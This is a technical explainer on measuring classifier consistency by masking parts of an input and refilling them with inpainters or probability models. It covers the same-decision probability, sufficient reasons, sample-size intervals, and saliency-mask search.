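# Testing a classifier by refilling masked parts of its input

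## Masking part of an input, refilling it and counting the classes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by kind of animal, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and reading those numbers gives little idea of why a network put a particular photograph in a particular class. One family of methods therefore changes the input and observes how the output responds. A tester hides part of the input, has a generative model (one that produces new images or text resembling its training data) fill the gap in many plausible ways, and counts how often the classifier still gives the same class. Researchers use these counts, and similar ones, to find which part of a picture a decision depends on, or to measure how much uncertainty comes from missing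 content.

Suppose a classifier returns "goose" for a photograph of a goose on a lake. The tester puts a mask over the goose's head. The mask is the set of pixels that the test hides and replaces, and the rest of the image, which stays unchanged, is the visible part. An inpainter, which is any method or model that fills the masked part of an image from the visible part, then paints in a head. Running it twenty times gives twenty complete images, called completions, with different heads, some dark and some pale. If the classifier returns "goose" for 18 of them and "swan" for the other two, the consistency is 18 out of 20, or 90%.

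In steps:

1. Record the class that the classifier gives to the original input.
2. Choose a mask.
3. Draw n completions independently of one another, leaving the visible part untouched.
4. Run the classifier on each completion.
5. Divide the number of completions that got the original's class by n.

Write v for the visible part, m for the original content of the mask and C for the class the classifier chooses. The share in step 5 estimates this probability:

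consistency = Pr[ C(v, m′) = C(v, m) ], with m′ drawn from p(m′ | v)

Here p(m′ | v) is the distribution of content that could fill the gap, given what is visible. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) use the same definition for features of any kind and call the exact value the same-decision probability. For a few simple models, it can be calculated without sampling, as the next section shows. Without the condition "given v", the generator could put a teapot where the head was, and the count would mostly measure how the classifier handles nonsense. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) also make a formal argument for this condition. In *Explaining by Removing*, which brings 26 explanation methods under one framework, they argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way of removing features that agrees with the standard axioms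 of probability.

Consistency is the share of refills that the classifier puts in the same class as the original input, whether or not that class is correct. If the bird is a swan and the classifier got it wrong, a consistency of 90% means that it gives the same wrong class for nine refills in ten.

### Confidence, and other summaries of the same completions

Most classifiers compute a probability for every class and choose the class with the highest. With two classes, the classifier compares one probability with a threshold, often one half. Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen class on one input. Computing it takes a single run, but a classifier with 95% confidence is not necessarily right 95% of the time.

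Consistency depends only on which class the classifier chooses, so it can stay high when confidence falls sharply and drop when confidence barely changes. If the classifier gives "goose" 0.95 on the original and 0.55 on each of the twenty completions, consistency is 100%, although the hidden head evidently mattered. If a two-class classifier gives the class it chose 0.52 on the original and 0.48 on every completion, consistency is zero, although the probability has hardly changed. Wang and colleagues raise this as an objection to the same-decision probability, since a completion that barely clears the threshold counts as much as one at 0.99. They prefer the expected prediction, the classifier's output probability averaged over completions. Subtracting it from the probability on the original gives the average drop in confidence, which is 0.40 in the first example and 0.04 in the second.

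Two further summaries leave the original's class out of account altogether. One is the share of completions that fall in whichever class is most common among them. The other is the entropy of the class counts, −Σ f log₂ f, where f is the share of each class; it is zero when all completions agree and grows as they scatter over more classes. For an original classified as "goose", the figures can look like this:

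| Classes of the 20 completions | Consistency | Share of the most common class | Entropy of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 goose, 2 swan | 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 2 goose, 18 swan | 10% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 20 swan | 0% | 100% | 0 bits |
| 10 goose, 10 swan | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 10 goose, 1 each of ten other classes | 50% | 50% | 2.66 bits |

In the third row, all the completions get the same class, but that class differs from the original's. This happens when the original class depended on something under the mask that the inpainter never puts back.

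### Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the chosen class changes.

All completions of one photograph share the pixel values of the visible part, so they lie in a slice of the input space, concentrated where the generator puts plausible content. Consistency measures how much of that plausible content lies in the original's class, not how far the original is from the class boundary. The boundary may pass very close to the original in a direction that no plausible goose's head would take, and the classifier will still label all twenty completions "goose". If even one completion gets a different class from the original, though, the class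 must change somewhere along a gradual blend between the two images, which share the same visible part.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make the classifier get it wrong. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) touch on why such alterations exist in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, noting that with a thousand classes, the input space offers many degrees of freedom for raising the probability of any of the 999 wrong ones. An attacker searches for these alterations deliberately, whereas an inpainter fills the gap with what usually goes there and has practically no chance of producing an attacker's pattern by accident. A classifier can therefore give highly consistent answers across refills even when an adversarial example lies very close to the input. If the input already contains an attacker's pattern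 and the mask happens to cover it, however, refilling removes the pattern, and a later section discusses detectors that exploit this.

### Where the completions come from

The simplest generator is a fitted Gaussian. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, slid a window of 10 by 10 pixels across the image, put a square of 14 by 14 around it, and treated all the pixel values in the square as jointly Gaussian. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of such squares, and v now stands for the rim alone, then the content of the window given the rim is again Gaussian, with

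mean μₘ + Σₘᵥ Σᵥᵥ⁻¹ (v − μᵥ) and covariance Σₘₘ − Σₘᵥ Σᵥᵥ⁻¹ Σᵥₘ

The mean shifts from the average patch towards values that fit the rim, and the covariance describes how much the fill can still vary given the rim. They drew ten fills for each window, averaged the classifier's probabilities, and compared the average with the probability on the original image, in log-odds. One image took between 20 and 70 minutes, depending on the network. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) criticises the method because it is slow, a Gaussian describes natural images badly, and a small square carries no information about the rest of the scene. If the mask were the size of a goose's head, the Gaussian would probably fill it with smudges of about the right colour.

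Inpainting networks take the whole scene into account. Chang and colleagues used an existing one trained as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce fills that a second network cannot tell from real image content. They also tried a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a distribution over codes and decodes it again, and found that its mean output worked better than random samples from it. The mean output is a sensible choice for a single good fill but useless for counting, because all twenty runs return the same picture and the consistency can only be 0% or 100%.

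Diffusion models remove this difficulty. They start from random noise and turn it into an image in many small steps. *RePaint* (2022), an early method for inpainting with them, adds fresh noise at every step, so repeated runs on one photograph produce different heads. It also needs no training on particular mask shapes. More recent work mostly uses a ready-made diffusion inpainter. For example, in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) filled each masked image five times, using FLUX.1 Fill for one of their two image collections.

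*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compares how people and vision-language models (models that take images and produce text) describe a scene after an object has been removed. Its main inpainter, Nano Banana 2, is a general-purpose image editor and may also change content outside the mask, which could affect the comparison. In addition, any inpainter fills the masked region according to its own prior, meaning its built-in expectations about what scenes contain. The study therefore repeated the test with a GAN-based inpainter, and the difference between people and models remained. This supports that one result, but it doesn't establish whether inpainters sample the right distribution, which the section on grey patches discusses.

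*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) replaces one word in a text with a mask symbol and uses BERT, a masked language model trained to predict missing words, to give every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The method then runs the classifier on each candidate above a probability cut-off and weights the outputs by those probabilities. To get the consistency, one would instead add up the probabilities of the candidates that leave the class unchanged, rescaling if the cut-off has removed some. This needs no random sampling for a single word, but two gaps and a vocabulary of 30,000 already give 900 million pairs, so sampling becomes necessary again.

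### How many completions are enough

If each completion keeps the original class with the same unknown probability, independently of the others, the count behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) with p the observed share, serves badly here. For 18 out of 20 it runs from 77% to 103%. For 20 out of 20 it shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if twenty draws had settled the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both failures on a benchmark of twenty questions for language models, where the arithmetic is the same. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one; Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already recommended Wilson's for small samples. With z = 1.96 it is

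[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, this gives a range of about 70% to 97%. A Bayesian interval with a flat prior is almost identical. So the goose whose head "hardly matters", because 90% of the completions left the class unchanged, may have a true consistency of 70%. A hundred completions with 90 unchanged would narrow the range to about 83% to 94%, but would take five times as much computation.

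Unanimous results are easier to misread. Let q be the flip rate, the probability that a completion changes the class. The chance of seeing no flip in five draws is (1 − q)⁵, which equals 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.45. So even if all five completions leave the class unchanged, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the flip rate is still about 45%. With 20 unchanged completions out of 20, the limit is 14%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 completions without a flip, and getting it below 1% takes 299. For a large number n of completions without a flip, the limit is roughly 3/n.

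Published work often uses far fewer draws, which is enough for some purposes. Vashurin and colleagues draw five completions per image but judge their scores over whole collections (one has 500 images), so much of the noise in single images averages out. Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference beyond ten draws, but in their maps each pixel's value is an average over many overlapping windows. Neither case shows that five or ten draws are enough for a verdict on one photograph.

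All these intervals account only for random sampling error. If an inpainter paints a goose's head on every white bird, ten thousand completions will give a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

### Three choices that fix what the test measures

A consistency figure means little unless the reader knows which mask the tester used, where the completions came from, and how the tester combined the results into a single number. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how much each choice can change the result. The researchers tested a detector of harbour seals on 44 drone photographs from Glacier Bay in Alaska. They made one fill per photograph for each kind of edit, so their flip rate is a share of photographs and doesn't measure how much the results vary between different fills of the same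 photograph.

When the seals were masked and filled with ice or water, the detector found no seal in 36 of the 44 pictures, a flip rate of 82%. Replacing the surroundings and keeping the seals removed detections in only 42 of 660 composites, or 6.4%. Those backgrounds, which included offices and cityscapes, were generated without regard to the seal, so they are not strictly completions. When the inpainter was asked for boats in place of the seals, the flip rate fell from 82% to 59%. Only 20 of the 44 edits produced a convincing boat, and the detector took half of those for seals. The paper summarises the first experiment with a flip rate of 0.82 and an average drop in confidence of 0.588. The text describes that drop as covering the eight pictures in which a detection survived, but the formula averages over all 44.

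Some methods resemble this test but measure something else. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a detector of adversarial text, replaces important words one at a time with the mask symbol, never refills them, and measures how far the model's internal representation of the text moves. It does not count classes. A flat grey patch is also a source of fills, but it gives the same fill every time and can leave enough information to identify the class. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), a classifier still named 13.3% of birds correctly after grey had covered the whole bird.

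Covert and colleagues also sort explanation methods by three choices, but theirs are how a method removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it condenses the results for many sets of removed features into a score for each feature. The method described here instead summarises results over the completions of one mask. The cases that follow differ in all three respects. The exact calculations assume a distribution, whereas the image studies must rely on an inpainter. The search for decisive regions tries many masks on one picture, and the work on uncertainty uses entropies instead of the count.

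## Classifiers whose consistency can be calculated exactly

Suppose a clinic's rule returns "positive" for a patient when at least two of three tests, A, B and C, are positive. One patient is positive on A and B and negative on C, so the rule returns "positive". A tester then masks B and C and leaves A visible. Since A is positive, a completion keeps the class if at least one of B and C is positive, so the consistency is one minus the probability that both are negative. If B and C are independently positive with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, the consistency is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92. If both probabilities are 0.5, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The two results differ only because the distribution of the completions changed, since the classifier, patient and mask are the same.

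The separate probabilities of B and C do not settle the figure either, because the two results may depend on each other:

| Probability that B and C are positive | How they are linked | Probability that both are negative | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | independent | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | independent | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | C is positive only if B is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
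| 0.8 and 0.6 | never both negative | 0 | 1.00 |

A generator that fills in each test at the right rate but ignores the link between the tests gives 0.92 in each of the last three rows.

### Same-decision probability and expected prediction

When the features take finitely many values, the same-decision probability (SDP) and the expected prediction (EP) are sums over all possible contents m′ of the mask. With v, m and C as in the previous section's formula for consistency, and f for the output probability of the positive class, Wang and colleagues define them as

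SDP(v) = Σ p(m′ | v) · [ C(v, m′) = C(v, m) ]

EP(v) = Σ p(m′ | v) · f(v, m′)

The square bracket equals 1 if the classes agree and 0 if they don't. For the clinic's rule, which outputs only 0 or 1, the SDP and the expected prediction are equal. They differ if the classifier instead outputs 0.05, 0.30, 0.60 or 0.95 for none, one, two or three positive tests, and returns "positive" when the output is at least 0.5. It assigns the same classes as before, so the SDP is still 0.92 under the first distribution and 0.75 with fair coins. The expected prediction is 0.48 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.60 + 0.08 × 0.30 ≈ 0.74 under the first distribution and about 0.61 with fair coins.

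For an input with the class "positive", a high expected prediction guarantees some consistency. Let E be the expected prediction, which is the average output over completions, T the decision threshold, and U the highest output that any completion can produce. Completions below the threshold have outputs less than T, and the others have outputs of at most U. If E is greater than T, the consistency, or the probability that a completion is also classified as positive, is therefore at least (E − T)/(U − T).

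SDP ≥ (EP − T) / (U − T)

In the clinic example, this bound is only 0.54 where the true value is 0.92, and 0.25 where it is 0.75. Wang and colleagues show that no better bound follows from EP, T and a tight U alone, because the outputs could be arranged to bring the SDP arbitrarily close to this one.

Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi introduced the same-decision probability (SDP) in 2010 for decisions based on noisy sensors, before it was used in explanation. The hidden values are unknown in that setting, so there is no full record to compare with. Their definition instead compares with the decision that the visible evidence alone supports, and the SDP is the probability that this decision would stay the same once the missing values were known. For the patient above, both definitions give the same result if A alone leads to "positive". For a patient who is positive on A and negative on B and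 C, the full record gives "negative". Only 8% of the completions under the first distribution also give "negative", so the SDP is 0.08 when the reference is the full record and 0.92 under the older definition.

Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, work through a case in which two sensors both report a fault. A Bayesian network, which describes the joint distribution of many variables through a graph of dependencies, serves as both classifier and generator. Given the two readings, the probability of a fault is 0.88, above the threshold of 0.6. Each sensor may be truthful, stuck on "positive" or lying, which makes nine combinations. Four of them leave the probability of a fault above 0.6, and their combined probability, 0.975, is the same-decision probability (SDP). Averaging the probability of a fault over all nine combinations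 gives 0.88 again, because a probability averaged over everything one might still learn equals the probability before learning it. So when one model is both classifier and generator, the SDP adds information to the model's original confidence, but the expected prediction only repeats it.

A more confident decision can have a lower SDP. In one of their examples, the threshold is 0.5 and the probability of an intrusion given two sensor readings is 0.775. In a variant with other sensors, the probability is 0.599. The SDP is 0.781 for the first decision but 1.0 for the second, because the unread sensors in the variant are too weak to reverse the decision. The SDP also depends on the threshold, and Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, derives properties for studying this dependence. With the two fault sensors, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.85 leaves the decision unchanged but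 lowers the SDP from 0.975 to about 0.879, since one of the four combinations gives a probability of only 0.82, which is below the new threshold.

The SDP can also be averaged over the values that the visible features might take, and this average can be used to choose which features to leave visible. The features that best preserve the full decision are not always the ones that best predict the truth. *Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks* (Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, 2017) gives the example of a programme chair who would accept a paper only if both reviewers liked it, but has time to read only one evaluation. The second reviewer's evaluation is the most informative about the paper's true quality, and a decision based on it agrees with the full decision for 90% of papers. A decision based on the area chair's summary agrees for 92%, although the summary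 is the least informative about quality.

### Exact calculation without listing every completion

Thirty masked yes-or-no features have more than a billion completions, so summing over them one by one soon becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this computation for a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that the features are independent once the class is known. The log-odds of the positive class (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative) are then a sum in which each feature value adds a fixed weight.

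Their small example has three masked features, log-odds of 0 before any of them is known, and a threshold of 0. The first feature adds 3.0 if it is positive and −2.17 if it is negative. Each of the other two adds 1.22 or −1.22. If the first is positive, the total is at least 0.56 whatever the other two are, so all four completions on that branch keep the class, and the algorithm adds the probability of the whole branch at once. If the first two are both negative, the total is at most −2.17 whatever the third is, so the algorithm drops that branch. It visits 7 nodes of the search tree instead of 15. On a chess data set with 30 masked features and 1.6 billion completions, the algorithm took 15.5 seconds, while plain enumeration did not finish within the 20-minute limit.

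This search can still take exponential time. Computing the SDP is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of features would also lead to fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known ones. For Bayesian networks in general, the problem is complete for PP^PP, a class that contains much harder counting problems. Choi and colleagues translate the network into a logical circuit and then compute the SDP in time proportional to the circuit's size, but the circuit may become very large.

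The expected prediction often takes much less computation than the SDP. For a classifier that adds up many small contributions, one can average each contribution separately and add the results, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The SDP depends on whether the total crosses a threshold, so computing it requires the distribution of the total. Wang and colleagues use this difference by learning the feature distribution as a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that gives exact marginal and conditional probabilities in a single pass. They can then compute the expected log-odds exactly for ensembles of decision trees, in time proportional to the circuit's size.

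### Sufficient reasons

An exact calculation can also show that no completion changes the class. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, describe a classifier that classifies a patient, Susan, as susceptible to a disease. She is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. Her age and blood type together guarantee this class whatever her weight, but neither does so alone. A set of characteristics that guarantees the class, with none superfluous, is called a sufficient reason. Some definitions allow superfluous characteristics and require only that every completion keep the class.

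The counterpart to a sufficient reason is a necessary reason, a smallest set of features that can be changed to flip the class. Susan's age is one, since the classifier would not judge her susceptible if she were under 55. Her weight and blood type together form another, though only some changes to them flip the class. The visible part guarantees the class exactly when the mask contains no necessary reason. A sufficient reason therefore proves that no change to the masked features can create an adversarial example.

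When features have more than two values, a list of the visible values can be more specific than the classification requires. Susan would have been classified the same way with blood type B as with type A. Ji and Darwiche extend the definition so that the reason becomes "at least 55, and blood type A or B".

Guaranteeing the same decision for every completion usually requires keeping many features visible. The probabilistic relaxation requires only that the SDP be at least a chosen threshold δ, such as 0.95. In the clinic example, a positive test A is not a sufficient reason for "positive", because B and C could both be negative. With δ = 0.9, it is a probabilistic sufficient reason if B and C are independently positive with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, but not if both probabilities are 0.5.

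Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, show how many fewer features need to stay visible when the guarantee is relaxed. Their example classifier has 1,000 features, each 0 or 1. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others each have a weight of 1, and the class is "positive" if the weighted sum is at least 1,250. In the input, every feature is 1. A full guarantee requires 251 visible features, the first and any 250 of the others. If only the first stays visible and the other 999 are set independently to 0 or 1 with equal probability, about 500 of them will be 1, and only 250 are needed. Getting fewer than 250 would require a result about 16 standard deviations below the mean, so the SDP is above 0.999999.

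An attacker who controls the 999 masked features can still flip the class by setting 750 of them to zero. Accepting 0.999999 instead of certainty shrinks the explanation by a factor of 251, but the explanation no longer proves that no adversarial example exists within the mask.

### Searching for small subsets in decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature after another along a branching path until it reaches a leaf with a class. Every completion ends in exactly one leaf. If the features are independent, the probability of reaching a leaf whose path fits the visible part is the product of the probabilities of the masked values along that path. The consistency for a given mask is the sum of these probabilities over the leaves with the original class. This sum is quick to calculate, but finding a small visible part that meets the target is difficult because n features have 2ⁿ subsets.

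When the guarantee must cover every completion, a simple procedure can find a set of visible features with nothing superfluous. It starts with every feature visible, tries masking them one at a time, and keeps a feature masked only if the guarantee still holds. This works because making more features visible can never destroy such a guarantee. A different set may be smaller, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard even for decision trees.

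This no longer holds when the required consistency is below 100%. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) give a tree with three features for which revealing features can lower the consistency. The tree returns "positive" unless exactly two of the three features are 1, so an input of three ones is positive. If all three features are masked and refilled by fair coin flips, five of the eight possible completions are positive, or 62.5%. With one or two features visible, the share falls to 50%. With δ = 5/8, masking any single feature misses the target, so the procedure stops at its first step and never tests masking all three, which would meet the target.

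Arenas and colleagues prove that when δ is part of the input, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a set from which no feature or group of features can be removed, unless P = NP. Finding the smallest set is hard for every fixed δ. They assume independent features, each with probability one half, but the problems are also hard for any family of distributions that includes this case. Approximating the smallest set does not help much, because fast algorithms for trees must sometimes return sets that are larger by a factor almost proportional to the number of features, as Subercaseaux and colleagues report from earlier work.

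The problem is easier for some kinds of tree. If changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn "positive" into "negative", as in the clinic's rule, masking one feature at a time works again for any δ. Trees whose branches share few features with the rest of the tree are also easier. For other trees, Arenas and colleagues encode the problem as a logical formula and use a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true.

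Neural networks are harder still. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) summarises the results for full guarantees. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees and Σ₂ᵖ-hard, one level above NP, for neural networks. Finding the smallest set of features whose change flips the class is easy for trees but NP-hard for networks.

In practice, one can settle for a set that may not be the best. Wang and colleagues use a beam search, which starts with no features visible and adds them one at a time. At each step, it tries adding each remaining feature to each of the b sets it has kept, ranks the resulting sets by expected prediction, and keeps the best b. With n features and a final size of k, this takes at most about n × k × b evaluations.

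They tested the search on images of handwritten threes and fives with 28 by 28 black or white pixels. Over 50 images, ten well-chosen visible pixels gave an average SDP of 0.99, estimated from 10,000 completions per set. They also ran Anchors, an earlier method that samples altered inputs from its own perturbation scheme, with a target of 0.95. The sets it returned averaged an SDP of only 0.66 under the learned distribution of digits, while the beam search reached 0.86 with sets of the same size. Part of this gap may come from the difference between Anchors' perturbation scheme and the learned distribution. Anchors doesn't always fall short, since it reached 0.98 on census records with 11 features. The comparison also favours the beam search, because the circuit that guided the search also supplied the test completions.

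For the census records, a full guarantee needed 39% of the features on average, while an average SDP of 0.95 needed 18%, or two features out of eleven.

### Linear models with binary features

A linear model adds up weighted feature values and compares the total with a threshold. Finding the best subset is easy for these models, but calculating the consistency exactly is hard; the reverse is true of decision trees. The calculation is #P-hard even when fair coin flips fill in the masked features, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

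Subercaseaux and colleagues give each feature a score for how much its present value helps the class. In one of their examples, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, the threshold is 5, and the input is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The total is 6, so the class is "positive". The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. The third feature helps because its weight is negative and its value is 0. With nothing visible, the consistency is 1/4. Revealing the three highest-scoring features in order raises it to 1/2, then 7/8, then 1. When fair coin flips set the hidden features, the k features with the highest scores always give the highest consistency of any k features.

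A binary search can then find the right k, using consistencies estimated from random completions. An estimate is unreliable when the true value is very close to δ, so the algorithm picks its target at random from a small interval around δ, which makes such a near-tie unlikely. The running time is polynomial, but it grows with the inverse square of both the tolerance and the permitted failure probability. With 500 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives more than a hundred million completions per step. The ranking by scores also depends on the features being fair coins. If they have different probabilities, the highest scores need not give the best set, because revealing a helpful value adds little when nearly every completion has it anyway.

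### A linear classifier with Gaussian completions

The consistency of a linear classifier has a simple formula if the features are continuous and the completions are Gaussian. Let the score be s = w·x + b, where the class is "positive" if s > 0. Let w_v and w_m be the weights of the visible and masked pixels, and let y be +1 if the original class is "positive" and −1 otherwise. The masked content m′ follows a Gaussian distribution with conditional mean μ and covariance Σ given the visible part.

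1. The score of a completion is w_v·v + b + w_m·m′, and only the last term varies.
2. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian values is itself Gaussian. The score therefore has mean s̄ = w_v·v + b + w_m·μ and variance w_mᵀ Σ w_m.
3. A completion keeps the class if its score has the same sign as y.

Hence, with Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

consistency = Φ( y·s̄ / √(w_mᵀ Σ w_m) )

The distance to the decision boundary is a separate calculation. To reach it by changing only masked pixels, one needs a change d with w_m·d = −s. The shortest such change runs parallel to w_m, so its length is

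distance = |s| / ‖w_m‖

where ‖w_m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the score, and that amount is |s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Neither μ nor Σ appears in these distances. In the formula for the consistency, the original masked content appears only through y, the class it led to.

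Now take a mask of 1,000 pixels whose weights are alternately +0.1 and −0.1. The original score is 1, and the completions are centred on the actual content, so the mean score is 1 too. The absolute weights add up to 100, and a change of 0.01 per pixel therefore reaches the boundary. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. What the consistency is depends on how the completions vary. In each row of this table, every single pixel has a standard deviation of 0.2, twenty times the change that the attacker needs:

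| How the pixels vary | Standard deviation of the score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| all become brighter or darker together | 0 | 100% |
| independently of one another | 0.63 | 94% |
| together, in the attacker's pattern or its reverse | 20 | 52% |

A uniform shift in brightness doesn't change the score, because the positive and negative weights cancel. With independent noise, most of the contributions cancel. The score then has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √1000 × 0.1 ≈ 0.63, which gives a consistency of Φ(1/0.63), or about 94%. The contributions all add up only when the completions vary along the attacker's pattern. In that case, nearly half the completions cross the decision boundary, and the rest move further away from it.

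A classifier can therefore have high consistency and still have a nearby adversarial example, even when the classifier is as simple as possible and there is no sampling error. The boundary is only 0.32 from the original, and the independent completions are typically 6.3 away, yet 94% of them keep the class because almost all of that distance is in directions that don't change the score. The expected log-odds don't show how close the boundary is either. If the score is the log-odds, as in logistic regression, its average is 1 in all three rows because the average depends only on μ.

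With more masked pixels, the change an attacker needs is smaller relative to the variation among completions. With 100,000 masked pixels and weights of size 0.01, ‖w_m‖ is the same as before, so independent noise again gives 94%. But the absolute weights now add up to 1,000, so the attacker needs to change each pixel by only 0.001.

Consistency does measure distance in one special case, when the noise is independent, has the same standard deviation σ in every masked pixel and is centred on the actual content. The formula then reduces to Φ(distance/σ), which can be solved for the distance. An inpainter, which has no access to the actual content, does not produce such noise.

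An input can also be far from the boundary and have low consistency. With the same 1,000 weights but an original score of 10, an attacker needs a change of 0.1 per pixel, ten times as much as before. If typical content for the gap gives a mean score of −1, independent noise of 0.2 yields a consistency of about 6%, so nearly every completion changes the class.

For a neural network, the gradient of the score replaces the weights in these formulas, and it varies with the input. The calculation then holds only for changes small enough to leave the gradient nearly constant, and completions that give the goose a different head change the image far more than that. Researchers have to measure the shape of the boundary near real images, including adversarial ones.

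## Image regions whose replacement changes the decision

With a photograph, unlike in the examples so far, the tester usually doesn't know in advance which region to hide. The simplest way to find out is to try one small patch after another. Zintgraf and colleagues call this prediction difference analysis and take the basic idea from a 2008 paper by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko.

For each patch, the method averages the classifier's probability for a class c over S completions. It then compares this average, p̄, with the probability p on the original image:

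p̄ = (1/S) · Σ p(c | completion i)

weight of evidence = log₂( p / (1 − p) ) − log₂( p̄ / (1 − p̄) )

Suppose the probability of "goose" is 0.95 on the original image and averages 0.55 after refilling the head. The odds fall from 19 to about 1.2, so the weight of evidence is about 4 bits, where each bit is a halving of the odds. A negative value means refilling raised the probability, so the patch counted against the class. In a picture of a cockatoo, the bird's face counted for "cockatoo" and parts of its body against it, probably because the runner-up class was "white wolf".

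The Gaussian model from the first section generates the fills based on the rim around each window. A 10-by-10-pixel window has 46,225 possible positions in a 224-by-224 image, so one map with ten fills per position takes more than 460,000 classifier runs.

Zintgraf and colleagues also tried filling each patch with pixels copied from the same place in other photographs, regardless of the surrounding pixels. These fills gave high scores even to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, for example in a picture of a saxophone. With the Gaussian fill, a patch scores highly only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. They consider this an improvement, but there is an objection, discussed below.

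Trying one patch at a time can also miss evidence that occurs twice. If a photograph shows two geese, refilling either head may not change the predicted class because the other head is still there. Chang and colleagues therefore search over masks of any shape, including masks with several separate pieces.

### Learning a whole mask

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines two regions that the search can look for. The smallest destroying region is the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification, and the smallest sufficient region is the smallest one that allows a confident classification on its own. The mask covers the destroying region itself, or everything outside the sufficient region. A sufficient region resembles the sufficient reasons of the previous section, but it isn't proven to be sufficient, because the search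 tries only some of the possible fills.

Chang and colleagues turn each definition into a quantity to minimise. Let s be the log-odds of the original class on a completion, ln p − ln(1 − p), and let λ be the price of one pixel:

destroying region: minimise the average of s + λ · (number of hidden pixels)

sufficient region: minimise the average of −s + λ · (number of visible pixels)

With λ = 0.001, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, a thousand extra visible pixels are worth keeping only if they raise the log-odds by more than 1. Under the paper's convention that 1 marks a visible pixel, its printed formulas attach each penalty to the opposite count, but its verbal definitions require the version above. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, also puts the penalty for the sufficient region on the visible pixels.

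An image of 50,176 pixels has 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks, too many for the search to compare one by one. Instead, the search gives each pixel its own probability θ of staying visible and samples masks by drawing each pixel independently. It adjusts the probabilities until the sampled masks score well on average. The final grid of θ values serves as a saliency map, which shows how much each pixel matters.

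Coin flips create a difficulty, because a slightly different θ usually gives exactly the same 0 or 1, and the search then has no slope to follow. Chang and colleagues replace the flip with a draw from the Concrete distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1 that are mostly very close to one end. With u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a temperature t, and σ for the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the draw is

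z = σ( [ ln(θ/(1 − θ)) + ln(u/(1 − u)) ] / t )

For θ = 0.5 and u = 0.6, a temperature of 1 gives z = 0.6, a blend of original and fill. The temperature of 0.1 used in the paper gives z = 0.983, which is almost fully visible. Raising θ to 0.51 then increases z to 0.989. Because z changes with θ, the search can use the gradient.

One round of the search for a sufficient region goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of masks from the current probabilities.
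2. Have the inpainter fill each mask from its visible part.
3. Run the classifier on the completions and compute the log-odds of the original class.
4. Add the size penalty.
5. Adjust every θ a little in the direction that lowers the total.

All probabilities start at 0.5, and the search runs for 300 batches, which takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor maps. To keep the region from breaking up into dots, Chang and colleagues learn θ on a coarser grid of 56 by 56 cells and penalize differences between neighbouring cells.

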